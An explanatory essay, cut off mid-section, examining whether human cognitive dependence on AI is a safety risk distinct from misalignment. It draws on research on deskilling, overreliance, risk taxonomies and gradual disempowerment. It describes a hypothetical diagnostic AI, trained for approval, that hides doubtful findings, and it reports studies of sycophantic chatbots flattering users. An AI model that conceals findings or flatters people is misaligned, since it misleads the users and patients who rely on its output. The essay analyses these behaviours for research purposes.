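# Is human cognitive dependence on AI a safety risk separate from misalignment?

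## What dependence, reliance and misalignment mean

Cognitive dependence on AI is a lasting state in which a person can no longer do a mental task adequately without an AI system, or will not attempt it without one. People handed mental work to machines long before chatbots existed, and psychologists first studied the consequences in factories and cockpits. AI safety is a younger field that studies serious harm from AI systems. Much of its work concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend or would not endorse. Researchers disagree about whether dependence is a safety risk at all and, if it is, whether it is separate from misalignment or a slow form of it.

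The disagreement matters in practice because hospitals, companies and regulators count on human oversight as a safeguard. People monitor an AI system and correct or stop it when necessary, which works only while they can tell good output from bad. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relay the argument that weaker decision-making skills could impair oversight of AI in critical sectors, though they call such society-wide effects highly speculative for now.

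### One doctor, three failures

Reliance means acting on an AI's output in a particular case, whether or not the output is right. For example, a radiologist relies on an AI when it marks a suspicious spot on a chest scan and she orders a follow-up because of it. There is usually nothing wrong with this.

Now suppose the AI is misaligned. During training, the developer rewarded the system whenever radiologists accepted its reports without edits. Radiologists accept clean reports more readily than cluttered ones, so the training favoured a system that leaves out doubtful spots, even ones it has detected. Nobody wanted the system to do this. The fault is in its behaviour and would exist whoever read its reports.

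Researchers define misalignment differently. Bengio and colleagues count any propensity of an AI to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, count only cases where the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that training has made instinctive. But if an AI misses a tumour because nothing in it registered the tumour, they class that as a mistake, not misalignment. Dependence is much easier to count as misalignment under a broad definition, so some of the dispute over whether it is a separate risk is about what "misalignment" means.

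Overreliance means relying on an AI where it is wrong or beyond its competence, and it can happen even when the AI works as its makers intended. Suppose such an AI is weak on tumours that sit behind the heart, and it misses one. The radiologist would have seen the tumour had she looked properly, but she glances at the unmarked scan and signs it off. Like reliance, overreliance is something a person does on a particular occasion. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling, and usually unintentional. The opposite error is under-reliance, which in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, means rejecting correct AI advice.

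Dependence takes longer to develop. A radiologist might work with a good system for five years before the hospital's network fails for two days. She may then find that she no longer spots small tumours as well as she used to, or she may postpone every scan until the system comes back. In the first case, her unassisted performance (how well she does the task without the AI) has fallen below what the job requires. In the second, she is unwilling to test it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish the same two time scales in medicine. In the short term a doctor follows a wrong AI diagnosis, and in the long term the doctor's own diagnostic ability declines. There is some early evidence of this decline in colonoscopy.

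### Offloading, bias and lost skill

Several other terms describe how people get into these situations. The most general is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. A shopping list does this, and so does an AI that measures the nodules on a scan so that the radiologist doesn't have to. Offloading is often worthwhile because it frees attention for harder things. But *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes the possibility that an AI improves the joint result now while weakening what the user can do unaided later. In that case, a hospital that looked only at the accuracy of its finished reports would notice the improvement but not the decline in its radiologists' own skill.

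Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. A radiologist with this bias may overlook a tumour because the AI did not mark it, or order a needless biopsy because the AI marked a harmless scar. Overreliance is the act that this tendency sometimes causes, though tiredness or a full waiting room can cause it too. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

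Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the work. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. Our radiologist learned to read scans before the AI arrived, so she is at risk only of deskilling, while her trainee, who has never read a scan without the AI's marks on it, is at risk of never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a second-year resident who had a flawless AI-written clinical note but struggled to explain the reasoning in it. The paper also cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decision support, academic writing or research, while 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. It adds a third category, mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a faulty skill that passes for real learning.

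Never-skilling is easier to miss than deskilling because it is harder to measure. Researchers can compare a deskilled doctor's performance with her own earlier record. A trainee who never learned the skill has no such record, so researchers have to compare her with people who trained without the AI, who may also differ from her in other ways.

### Why overreliance and dependence come apart

People can overrely badly on AI by failing to use skills they still have. A radiologist in her first week with an AI might accept its wrong reading at the end of a long shift, yet read scans as well as ever without it the next morning. Ibrahim and colleagues give a similar example from programming, in which a developer accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

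Dependence can develop even if the AI never makes an error. If the AI has been right on every scan for five years, the radiologist has never accepted a wrong output and so has never overrelied on it, but she may still have lost the ability to work alone. Accuracy can speed this loss, because she has less reason to think a scan through herself when the system seldom fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noticed this in industrial control rooms and suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

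Each condition can still contribute to the other. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a loop in which people who leave their thinking to an AI lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves, which also makes them less able to judge how far to trust it. For example, a radiologist might come to depend on an AI that has made no errors, lose the ability to find small tumours, and then be less likely to notice when the AI misses one.

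Heavy use does not by itself amount to dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Under its classification rules, long, intensive exchanges of 30 to 100 messages or more do not count as "dependency" unless something else points to it, and neither does extensive use for coding or research. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely, to mean the integration of a technology into routine practice because it is useful, efficient or necessary. Most of the dependence that its 119 software practitioners described was of this functional kind. A programmer who uses an AI every day and could manage well without it is dependent in this sense, but not in the stricter sense of being unable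 or unwilling to do the work alone. A finding in one paper that dependence is common, or harmless, may therefore not hold under another paper's definition.

### Where the research came from

Researchers in human-AI teaming study how people and AI systems divide work, when people accept a machine's output, and how well the pair performs. Much of this research looks for complementarity, the term *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses for results that neither the person nor the AI could reach alone. Most of the field's questions come from older work on automation in factories, ships and aircraft.

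Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aviation. She mainly argued that automation takes away the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over demands the most skill, but the operator now gets little practice at it. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She was describing never-skilling, a problem that medical educators took up in relation to AI four decades later.

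In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse, for which they held designers and managers responsible, is automating tasks without due regard for the effect on the people who remain. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

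Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, separated trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. They argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

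Later studies of AI advice draw heavily on the idea that trust should match capability, and they typically measure case by case whether people accept good advice and reject bad. That is the right test for overreliance, but it can miss dependence altogether. If a radiologist's trust exactly matches the reliability of a system that is right 999 times in 1,000, she will be correct to rely on it nearly always, but she will get almost no practice. Bainbridge was concerned with what happens to the operator over the years, and studying that requires testing what the person can do with the machine off.

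### Three senses of "distinct"

The control systems in Bainbridge's plants followed the rules engineers had given them, and operators still lost skill. This shows that dependence is distinct from misalignment in one sense of that term, but the term has at least two other senses.

In the first sense, dependence is separate from misalignment if it has a different cause, meaning that it can arise while the AI behaves just as its developers and users want. The radiologist with the accurate system is an example, since she lost practice because the machine did the work well. Someone who disagrees could argue that some of the cause lies in the training if a company trained the system to win approval for each answer and never considered what five years of such answers would do to a doctor.

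A misaligned system harms patients through its own outputs. Dependence can leave a hospital with a doctor who is unable to diagnose patients during an outage, even if every diagnosis so far has been correct. The two can also cause the same harm. A patient's tumour may go unreported because the system suppressed the finding, or because the system missed it by mistake and the radiologist could not catch the error.

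Dependence and misalignment may also need different remedies. Shah and colleagues group AI risks by the kind of mitigation they require. For misalignment, they propose better training and oversight of the model, with monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. They put structural risks in a separate group. These are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single party at fault, and they often need new norms or institutions. Regular sessions of reading scans without AI might remedy the radiologist's dependence. Bainbridge proposed much the same for plant operators, who would take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that seemed impractical.

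Knowing what caused the dependence is not enough to choose a remedy. Suppose misalignment caused it, because training for approval produced a system that did all of the radiologist's thinking for her. Retraining the system would stop further damage, but she would still need practice to regain her ability to spot small tumours. Now suppose the AI behaved as everyone wished, so misalignment played no part. The best remedy could still be a change to the AI, such as an interface that hides its reading until she has entered her own. Even when dependence has a separate cause, it can make the harm from misalignment worse. The system that leaves out doubtful spots does the most damage when the radiologist using it cannot see them unaided.

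Published lists of AI risks also need careful reading, because giving two risks separate headings is a decision about how to organise a document and only weak evidence that their causes are separate. Bengio and colleagues discuss skill loss under systemic risks, which they define as risks that arise from changes in human behaviour, organisations or society rather than directly from what AI can do, and they put malfunctions in a different category. Ahmed and colleagues list "capability erosion" and "goal misalignment" as separate clusters, but they also argue that their clusters interact and trigger one another.

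### The three views

The first view is that harmful dependence is a safety risk in its own right, because people can lose skills and agency to an AI that does exactly what its makers intended. *Brainrot: Deskilling and Addiction are Overlooked AI Risks* (2026), hereafter *Brainrot*, represents this view.

The second view holds that harmful dependence is a form of misalignment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports this view by arguing that a system optimised for immediate helpfulness may undermine the long-term capabilities of the people it should assist. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) extends this concern to whole organisations and societies.

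The third view is that dependence on AI is ordinary tool use, in which people trade some skills for better results, as they have with many earlier technologies. De Souza Santos and colleagues come close to this view when they write that dependence is "not inherently problematic" and that its implications vary with the context and the task.

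## The case that dependence is a separate safety risk

The case for a separate risk begins with the observation that an AI's alignment and its users' dependence can vary independently. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI to rank emergency calls and send out crews. The AI may be aligned or misaligned, and the dispatchers may or may not be able to do the job without it, so there are four possible situations.

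| | Dispatchers can do the job without the AI | Dispatchers cannot do the job without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI aligned | Crews go to the right calls. An outage slows the service down. | Crews go to the right calls until the AI is absent, attacked or out of its depth. Then nobody can take over. |
| AI misaligned | Crews go to the wrong calls. Dispatchers can notice and overrule the AI. | Crews go to the wrong calls. Dispatchers are badly placed to notice or to take over. |

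The argument rests on the top right-hand cell. On an ordinary day, this service looks the same as the one in the cell to its left, because both send the right crews to the right calls. Then a cable fault cuts both services off from the AI for six hours. The dispatchers in the left-hand service go back to maps and telephones and work more slowly. Those in the right-hand service have either never ranked a call themselves or last did so eight years ago, and some of their patients die who would have lived under the other service. The AI did nothing wrong, so an inspector who had checked only its alignment would have passed both services.

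The bottom-right cell is worse for patients, but it already includes misalignment, so it cannot show that dependence is dangerous by itself.

### Testing the argument

Dependence is a separate safety risk only if four claims hold. One is that people can become dependent on an aligned AI. This claim holds under Shah and colleagues' narrow definition of misalignment, but it is less certain if misalignment includes any conflict with human intentions or values. If an ambulance service wanted its dispatchers to stay competent and the AI did all their thinking anyway, that is arguably such a conflict. If the managers were happy to let the skill go, the AI did not act against their wishes, yet patients face the same risk. People who see dependence as misalignment reply that a well-aligned AI would have prevented the harm.

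Research on why people rely too much on AI gives the claim some support. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes into features of the model, of the system around it and of the user. The model features include excessive agreeableness and a confident tone in wrong answers, which a developer could reasonably call alignment faults. But people also defer to an AI because they are short of time, because the task is more than they can process, or because they don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Those causes would remain even if the model were perfectly honest. The support is indirect because lasting dependence may have causes other than those of overreliance.

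The argument also assumes that the AI will sooner or later be unavailable, attacked or given tasks it can't handle. Unavailability is the case most clearly separate from misalignment, because networks fail, suppliers go bankrupt and regulators order systems off the market without any fault in the AI's behaviour. An attack that knocks the AI offline also makes it unavailable, but an attacker who takes control of the AI makes it behave in ways its developers did not intend. That is misalignment for as long as it lasts, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table.

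An aligned AI can still face situations it cannot handle. A chemical spill, for instance, might produce a pattern of calls unlike anything the AI met in training. If it recognised this and handed the calls back to the dispatchers, it would be acting as it should, but the dispatchers still could not deal with the calls. In practice, the handover might never happen, because current language models cannot reliably express uncertainty, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

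Dependence is a safety risk only if the dispatchers do much worse when the AI drops out than they would have done with their skills intact. They should be compared with dispatchers who used the same AI but kept in practice, because comparing them with the AI itself would only show that the AI is good. Experiments that take the AI away have begun to measure this gap. The risk also depends on what backup the service has. Hospitals depend on mains electricity but keep generators, and an ambulance service could keep a second AI from another supplier. That would cover one supplier's outage, but not an emergency that neither AI can handle.

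It is harder to establish that the harm is large enough to count as a safety risk. In an invented example, dispatchers handle 95% of calls correctly with the AI. Without it, practised dispatchers handle 85% correctly and out-of-practice ones 60%. The AI is unavailable one day in 1,000. Over the long run, a dependent service, whose dispatchers are out of practice, gets 94.965% of calls right, while a service with the same AI and practised dispatchers gets 94.990%. The lost skill therefore causes one extra mishandled call in 4,000. A service that refused the AI to protect its dispatchers' skills would do far worse than either, at 85%.

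So long-run averages do not support the case. It has to rest on the bad days being worse than an average suggests, and there are two reasons to expect that. A flood that cuts off the AI may also bring the most emergency calls of the year, and many services may lose the AI at the same moment. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when organisations in critical sectors adopt the same systems, their shared vulnerabilities can turn one failure into widespread disruption.

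Suppose 20 neighbouring services each lose their AI one day in 1,000. If the outages are independent, two or more services will be down on the same day about once in 14 or 15 years, and the rest can help. If all 20 buy from one supplier and its outages hit everyone, they will all go down together about once every three years. Each service loses the same number of days on average in both cases, but in the second no neighbour can help, and patients depend on what the dispatchers can still do without AI.

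The argument is therefore strongest for services where failure kills people, many organisations share a supplier, and nobody has arranged a fallback. It gives much less reason to consider it a safety problem when a copywriter can no longer write without a chatbot.

### How risk researchers classify it

Several published classifications separate dependence from misalignment. The best known is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risks from earlier frameworks. It has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, with most of the risks sorted into 24 categories. "Overreliance and unsafe use" is a category under human-computer interaction, while misalignment has its own category under AI system safety, failures and limitations.

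However, dependence in the strict sense does not fit neatly into the overreliance category. That category covers inappropriate relationships with chatbots, unsuitable use of AI in a medical emergency, and trust in or reliance on AI that leads to emotional or material dependence. A neighbouring category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may end up "cognitively enfeebled". The dispatchers who can no longer rank a call arguably belong there.

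The categories are also separate partly because Slattery and colleagues placed each risk in the one category that fit it best, even when it could have gone in two. A harm that involved both overreliance and misalignment would have been listed under only one category.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites an earlier overview that gives overreliance even more prominence, listing it as one of three broad pathways to catastrophe, alongside misalignment and a single point of failure. The 20 ambulance services that shared one supplier are an example of both overreliance and a single point of failure.

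Other researchers list dependence under a separate heading without claiming that it is a separate risk. Ahmed and colleagues list capability erosion apart from goal misalignment. They place it in the last of their four stages of collaboration, when an organisation has built AI into its routines and workers stop practising their skills. Yet they also describe "human-centered alignment" as keeping AI systems in line with human goals and preserving human agency, so an AI that erodes its users' agency would count as misaligned.

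It is similarly unclear whether Ibrahim and colleagues support treating dependence as a separate risk. They argue that language models, however capable, will not be as helpful or harmless as they could be if people overrely on them. Developers already train models to be helpful and harmless, so this asks them to do it more thoroughly. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe a further stage, "overdependence", in which someone uses AI more often than necessary and lets it replace their own judgement and learning. They say this creates the conditions for deskilling. But their position paper mainly argues that AI researchers should measure and reduce overreliance, and that would be true whether or not overreliance is a kind of misalignment.

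### How experts rate it

A separate category at least lets researchers ask how serious people think the risk is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 categories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

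"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 8th of 24 risks when the experts chose those that most concerned them, but only 20th by expected severity. To show their concern, all 272 experts picked up to three risks that they most expected to cause harm by 2030. Only those who claimed relevant knowledge rated severity, and 111 did so for overreliance. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

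Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more readily, or that experts were weighing concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation has some support, because the scale's ten areas of harm include physical injury, financial loss, democratic norms and privacy, but not lost skill or judgement. An expert who expected medicine to soon lose a generation of diagnosticians would have had to express this as deaths, money or rights, and to count only what would happen within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security harms than for gradual social changes.

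Even so, the low rank counts against the view that dependence is a major *safety* risk. A safety regulator would ask about deaths and financial losses, and the experts who said they knew most about overreliance expected less of this harm from it than from 19 other risks. A defender of the view can fairly reply that five years is too short for a harm that builds up over a career, which leaves the severity uncertain but doesn't show that it is high.

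The probabilities of catastrophe are weaker evidence than they seem. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. These risks include overreliance, but also toxic content and unequal performance across groups. For misalignment, assuming those precautions lowered the estimate from about 17% to 9%. Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts are not trained forecasters. Specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

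In their written comments, the experts described different harms. One described a slow erosion of judgement in healthcare, education and government that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another mentioned lawyers who had filed briefs containing cases an AI had made up, and estimated that one such incident could easily cost $10,000. Those lawyers had overrelied on AI, but nothing suggests that they had lost the ability to look up cases. An average rating across these views cannot show how severe the experts thought dependence was by itself.

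The experts rated healthcare 4 out of 5 for vulnerability to overreliance, reasoning that failures of medical AI immediately harm people. This fits the conclusion from the ambulance example that the argument is strongest where errors are deadly.

### How little research there is

Researchers at the leading AI conferences have given the subject almost no attention. In *Brainrot*, Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from 2022 to 2025. The papers came from three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They sorted the matches into areas such as hate speech, malicious use, misinformation, and threats to cognitive and mental health.

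About 18,000 papers appeared at these venues in 2025, and more than 2,000 of them were about AI safety. Only 10 dealt with cognitive and mental health threats. Two of those were about addiction, and none was about deskilling.

They also searched the technical reports and similar documents that seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had published about their models. They counted a topic as covered if the company discussed it, tested for it or said it meant to reduce it, whether or not it took any action. Even by this low standard, deskilling and addiction received far less coverage than the other areas.

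A keyword search can miss relevant work. It will miss a paper whose title and abstract use the phrase "skill decay" if that phrase is not on the list, and a paper on coding assistants that reports only in its results section how people did once the assistant was gone. The choice of venues matters too, since a doctor who studies deskilling is more likely to publish in a medical journal than at a machine-learning conference. Chalkidis and Søgaard partly addressed this by also searching a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which covers the human side of AI, and found a similar pattern there. The zero for deskilling is therefore good evidence that machine-learning researchers neglect the subject, but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

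Even a perfect count would measure attention rather than harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for the neglect:

- Companies give priority to risks that the law already covers.
- They have commercial reasons to work on whatever makes users trust the product.
- Cognitive harm is harder to identify than a violent image or a hateful sentence.
- Researchers prefer problems where they can make quick progress.
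- Academics tend to follow the industry's agenda.

They admit that the list reflects their own perception. All five explanations are plausible, but the count is equally compatible with many researchers having looked at the problem and judged it small. To show how severe the problem is, someone would have to find out how many people lose how much skill, and what happens to them and others as a result. The count does suggest that, if the problem is real, researchers will probably learn more from one more study of deskilling than from one more study of hate speech.

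*Brainrot* also gives less support to the idea of a separate field than its role in this debate might suggest. Chalkidis and Søgaard think safety and alignment research is too narrow, and they want its researchers to take up deskilling, partly by changing how models respond to users. Someone who regards dependence as misalignment could agree with this.

### From individuals to institutions

Some researchers think that widespread reliance on AI could do far more damage than a local disaster like a day of failed dispatching, because people could lose collective control over the institutions they live under. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that reason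 weakens, and so do the checks that depend on it. Saeri and colleagues, who draw on the argument, give withdrawing labour, consumer choice and voting as examples. People could lose control this way even if no AI seizes power and every system does exactly what its owner asks.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-related harms wear down a society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Dependence could contribute to this loss of resilience. The situation would then be the one in the top right-hand cell of the table, but at the scale of a country and with the shock in place of the cable fault.

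To connect either theory to the dispatchers, something like the following has to happen:

1. A dispatcher hands some calls to the AI, gets good results, and hands over more.
2. After several years she can no longer rank calls reliably without it.
3. Her service trains fewer dispatchers, drops its manual procedure and budgets for a smaller staff.
4. Courts, banks and ministries make similar changes, until they need very little human judgement to run.
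5. People who object have lost their leverage, and nobody can switch the AI off because nobody is left who could do the work.

The beginning of this chain is fairly believable. The essay *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, posted on the forum LessWrong, draws on its author's experience of handing work to an AI that did it well. The author is fairly confident that delegating successfully encourages people to delegate more, but much less confident that this ends in disempowerment rather than ordinary, useful offloading. Part of the worry is that each step makes sense at the time, so nothing warns the person that they have gone too far.

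The end of the chain is speculative, though some of the Delphi experts take it seriously. One feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. Another put the chance of catastrophic harm from lost human agency at 10% over five years, or 5% with practical precautions, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason.

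The argument is weakest where it moves from the dispatcher to her service and then to institutions in general. An organisation's competence is not the sum of its employees' skills. A hospital can perform heart surgery although most of its staff cannot, and an ambulance service could stay safe by keeping six well-practised dispatchers on call even if the other sixty lost their skills. Conversely, a service that dismisses its skilled dispatchers loses the ability to work without AI even though no individual has become less skilled.

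The theory of gradual disempowerment does not require individual dependence. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, which could happen even if people kept all their skills. Evidence that individuals are losing skills is therefore only modest evidence for the theory. Dependence matters mainly at the last step, because it would make the change harder to reverse. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI’s Negative Impacts* calls it an open question whether effects on individuals scale up, and notes that the evidence linking AI use to lost personal agency is largely correlational.

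A 2026 survey of 299 UK employees illustrates how limited the evidence is. Respondents worked in six sectors, including healthcare, finance and the public sector, for organisations that had formally introduced AI tools. They answered four questions about "cognitive dependency", such as whether they deferred to the AI's output and found it difficult to do tasks alone. Daily users reported the strongest effects on all four. Most respondents also said they felt confident in AI output after a brief review.

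These results fit the first two steps of the chain, but they also fit a much more mundane explanation. The survey was done only once and didn't test anyone's ability, so daily users may have found the tasks difficult before they started using AI. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a "brief" review, and a brief review is enough for a routine email.

Henley Business School's *AI attitudes* surveyed far more people, 2,900 full-time UK workers in 29 business sectors, and found that in 2026, 42% worried about dependency on AI tools. Their worry may overstate or understate any loss of skill. Both surveys asked individuals about themselves. To test the link between individuals and institutions, researchers would need to measure how well whole organisations function with the AI switched off.

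## The case that harmful dependence is a form of misalignment

In the ambulance example, an AI counted as aligned if it sent crews to the right calls. People who see harmful dependence as misalignment think this standard is too low. They argue that an AI should serve its users' interests, which for dispatchers include staying able to do their job. On this view, if eight years of correct rankings leave dispatchers unable to do their job in an outage, the AI has failed them and should not have been in the "aligned" row.

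*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* makes this argument by comparing AI with a human mentor. If a student keeps bringing coding problems for the mentor to work through, a good mentor eventually notices that the student is learning to ask for help instead of learning to code, and talks to the student about practice. Current AI systems rarely do this. They answer immediately and in full, and seldom refuse except for safety reasons. The paper calls deskilling an "underappreciated instance" of misalignment between what AI systems are rewarded for and what users need. It traces sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with or flatter users too much, to the same short-term rewards.

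### How training could produce dependence

Suppose a trainee accountant gives a chatbot a balance sheet that doesn't balance. The chatbot could send back a corrected sheet, or it could tell her which page the error is on and let her find it. Training could push it towards the corrected sheet as follows:

1. The trainee sees both answers and prefers the corrected sheet, because she wants to go home. She gives her rating within a minute.
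2. The developer collects many such ratings and uses them to train a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which answers people will like.
3. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces more of the answers that the preference model scores highly.
4. Two years later, the trainee cannot find an error in a balance sheet by herself. No rating recorded this loss, so nothing in the training counted against the corrected sheet.

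The chatbot therefore learns to give complete answers and seldom holds back, although nobody set out to make anyone dependent.

Suppose the corrected sheet is worth 10 points to the trainee today but loses her 6 in missed practice, for a total of 4. The hint is worth only 5 today but gains her 3 later, for a total of 8. Her ratings reflect only the value today, so training favours the corrected sheet, which is worth half as much to her overall. A senior partner who will never need to balance a sheet again has no later loss or gain, so training on the same ratings would favour the better answer for him or her.

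This account is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Its experiments measured how people performed after losing access to an AI, and did not compare AIs trained with different rewards. Developers also no longer rely on ratings alone. *Who's in Charge?* notes that they often add training examples generated from written descriptions of how the model should behave. And a chatbot might give complete answers simply because people ask for them.

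### What users want and what they would endorse

The argument depends on the difference between what a user wants now and what she would endorse on reflection. At six o'clock on a Friday, the trainee wants the corrected sheet. If she knew that a year of corrected sheets would make her fail her professional exams, she might wish the chatbot had made her find the errors herself, at least when she had no deadline. On the misalignment view, the chatbot should be aligned with this considered wish.

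A considered wish is much harder to train on than a rating, because the user has usually never formed one. A developer who guesses at it may build a chatbot that withholds help from adults for their own good. *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgements with its own, however good the intentions. A chatbot could avoid some of this by asking the trainee whether she wants to learn the method or just needs the sheet fixed.

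### Do people reward the wrong behaviour?

Research on sycophancy provides the best evidence that users can approve of responses that don't serve their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the writers 51% of the time. The tests ran in 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

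They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and half got one that didn't. Those with the agreeable chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

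In another experiment, participants read advice about an imagined conflict. Some believed that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery swayed them just as much. This suggests that a label saying "written by AI" would not protect people.

These results support the first step of the mechanism, because people gave higher ratings to answers that made them worse at judging their own conduct. But the experiments lacked a neutral chatbot. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disagreeable one to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the preference for the agreeable chatbot may just be a dislike of being scolded. The "dependence" in the title also refers to trust and a stated intention to return, measured after a single conversation,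 rather than to any loss of ability.

*Who's in Charge?* looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Its researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to rate the conversations for "situational disempowerment", in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment.

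Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. The researchers point out that even a low rate can mean many conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be about 76,000.

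The classifiers also rated how much people depended on the chatbot to function. In the severe cases, users asked it what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. The more dependent a user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had made these people dependent or people who were already struggling had turned to it.

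They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values. For example, some had sent a partner a message the chatbot wrote and regretted it at once. "It wasn't me" was a typical reaction. When users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, perhaps because the users hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

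This fits the idea that people approve of some help only until they see what it has done to them. But part of the reversal comes from the method, because the classifiers often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The same researchers tested the later steps of the mechanism more directly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, such as telling users what to do when the chatbot could have helped them decide, and generated 32 answers to each with a Claude model. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best from larger and larger sets of these answers. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly rose or fell as the sets grew. It should have risen if the preference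 model favoured such answers.

That is a problem for the strongest version of the argument, in which training on human approval steadily makes a chatbot's help more harmful. Apparently, a developer can train a preference model that largely avoids the bias towards harmful help in users' raw ratings. But the preference model did not favour less harmful answers either, so it would not correct a chatbot that already encouraged people to hand over their decisions. The prompts were artificial, and the classifier that judged the answers was inconsistent.

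None of this research measured the loss of a professional skill. Flattery misleads the user, as when a chatbot tells someone she was right to shout at her sister, but deskilling could happen even when the chatbot is accurate, as when it corrects a trainee's balance sheet. The evidence that approval rewards flattery is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it causes deskilling.

### What developers say they intend

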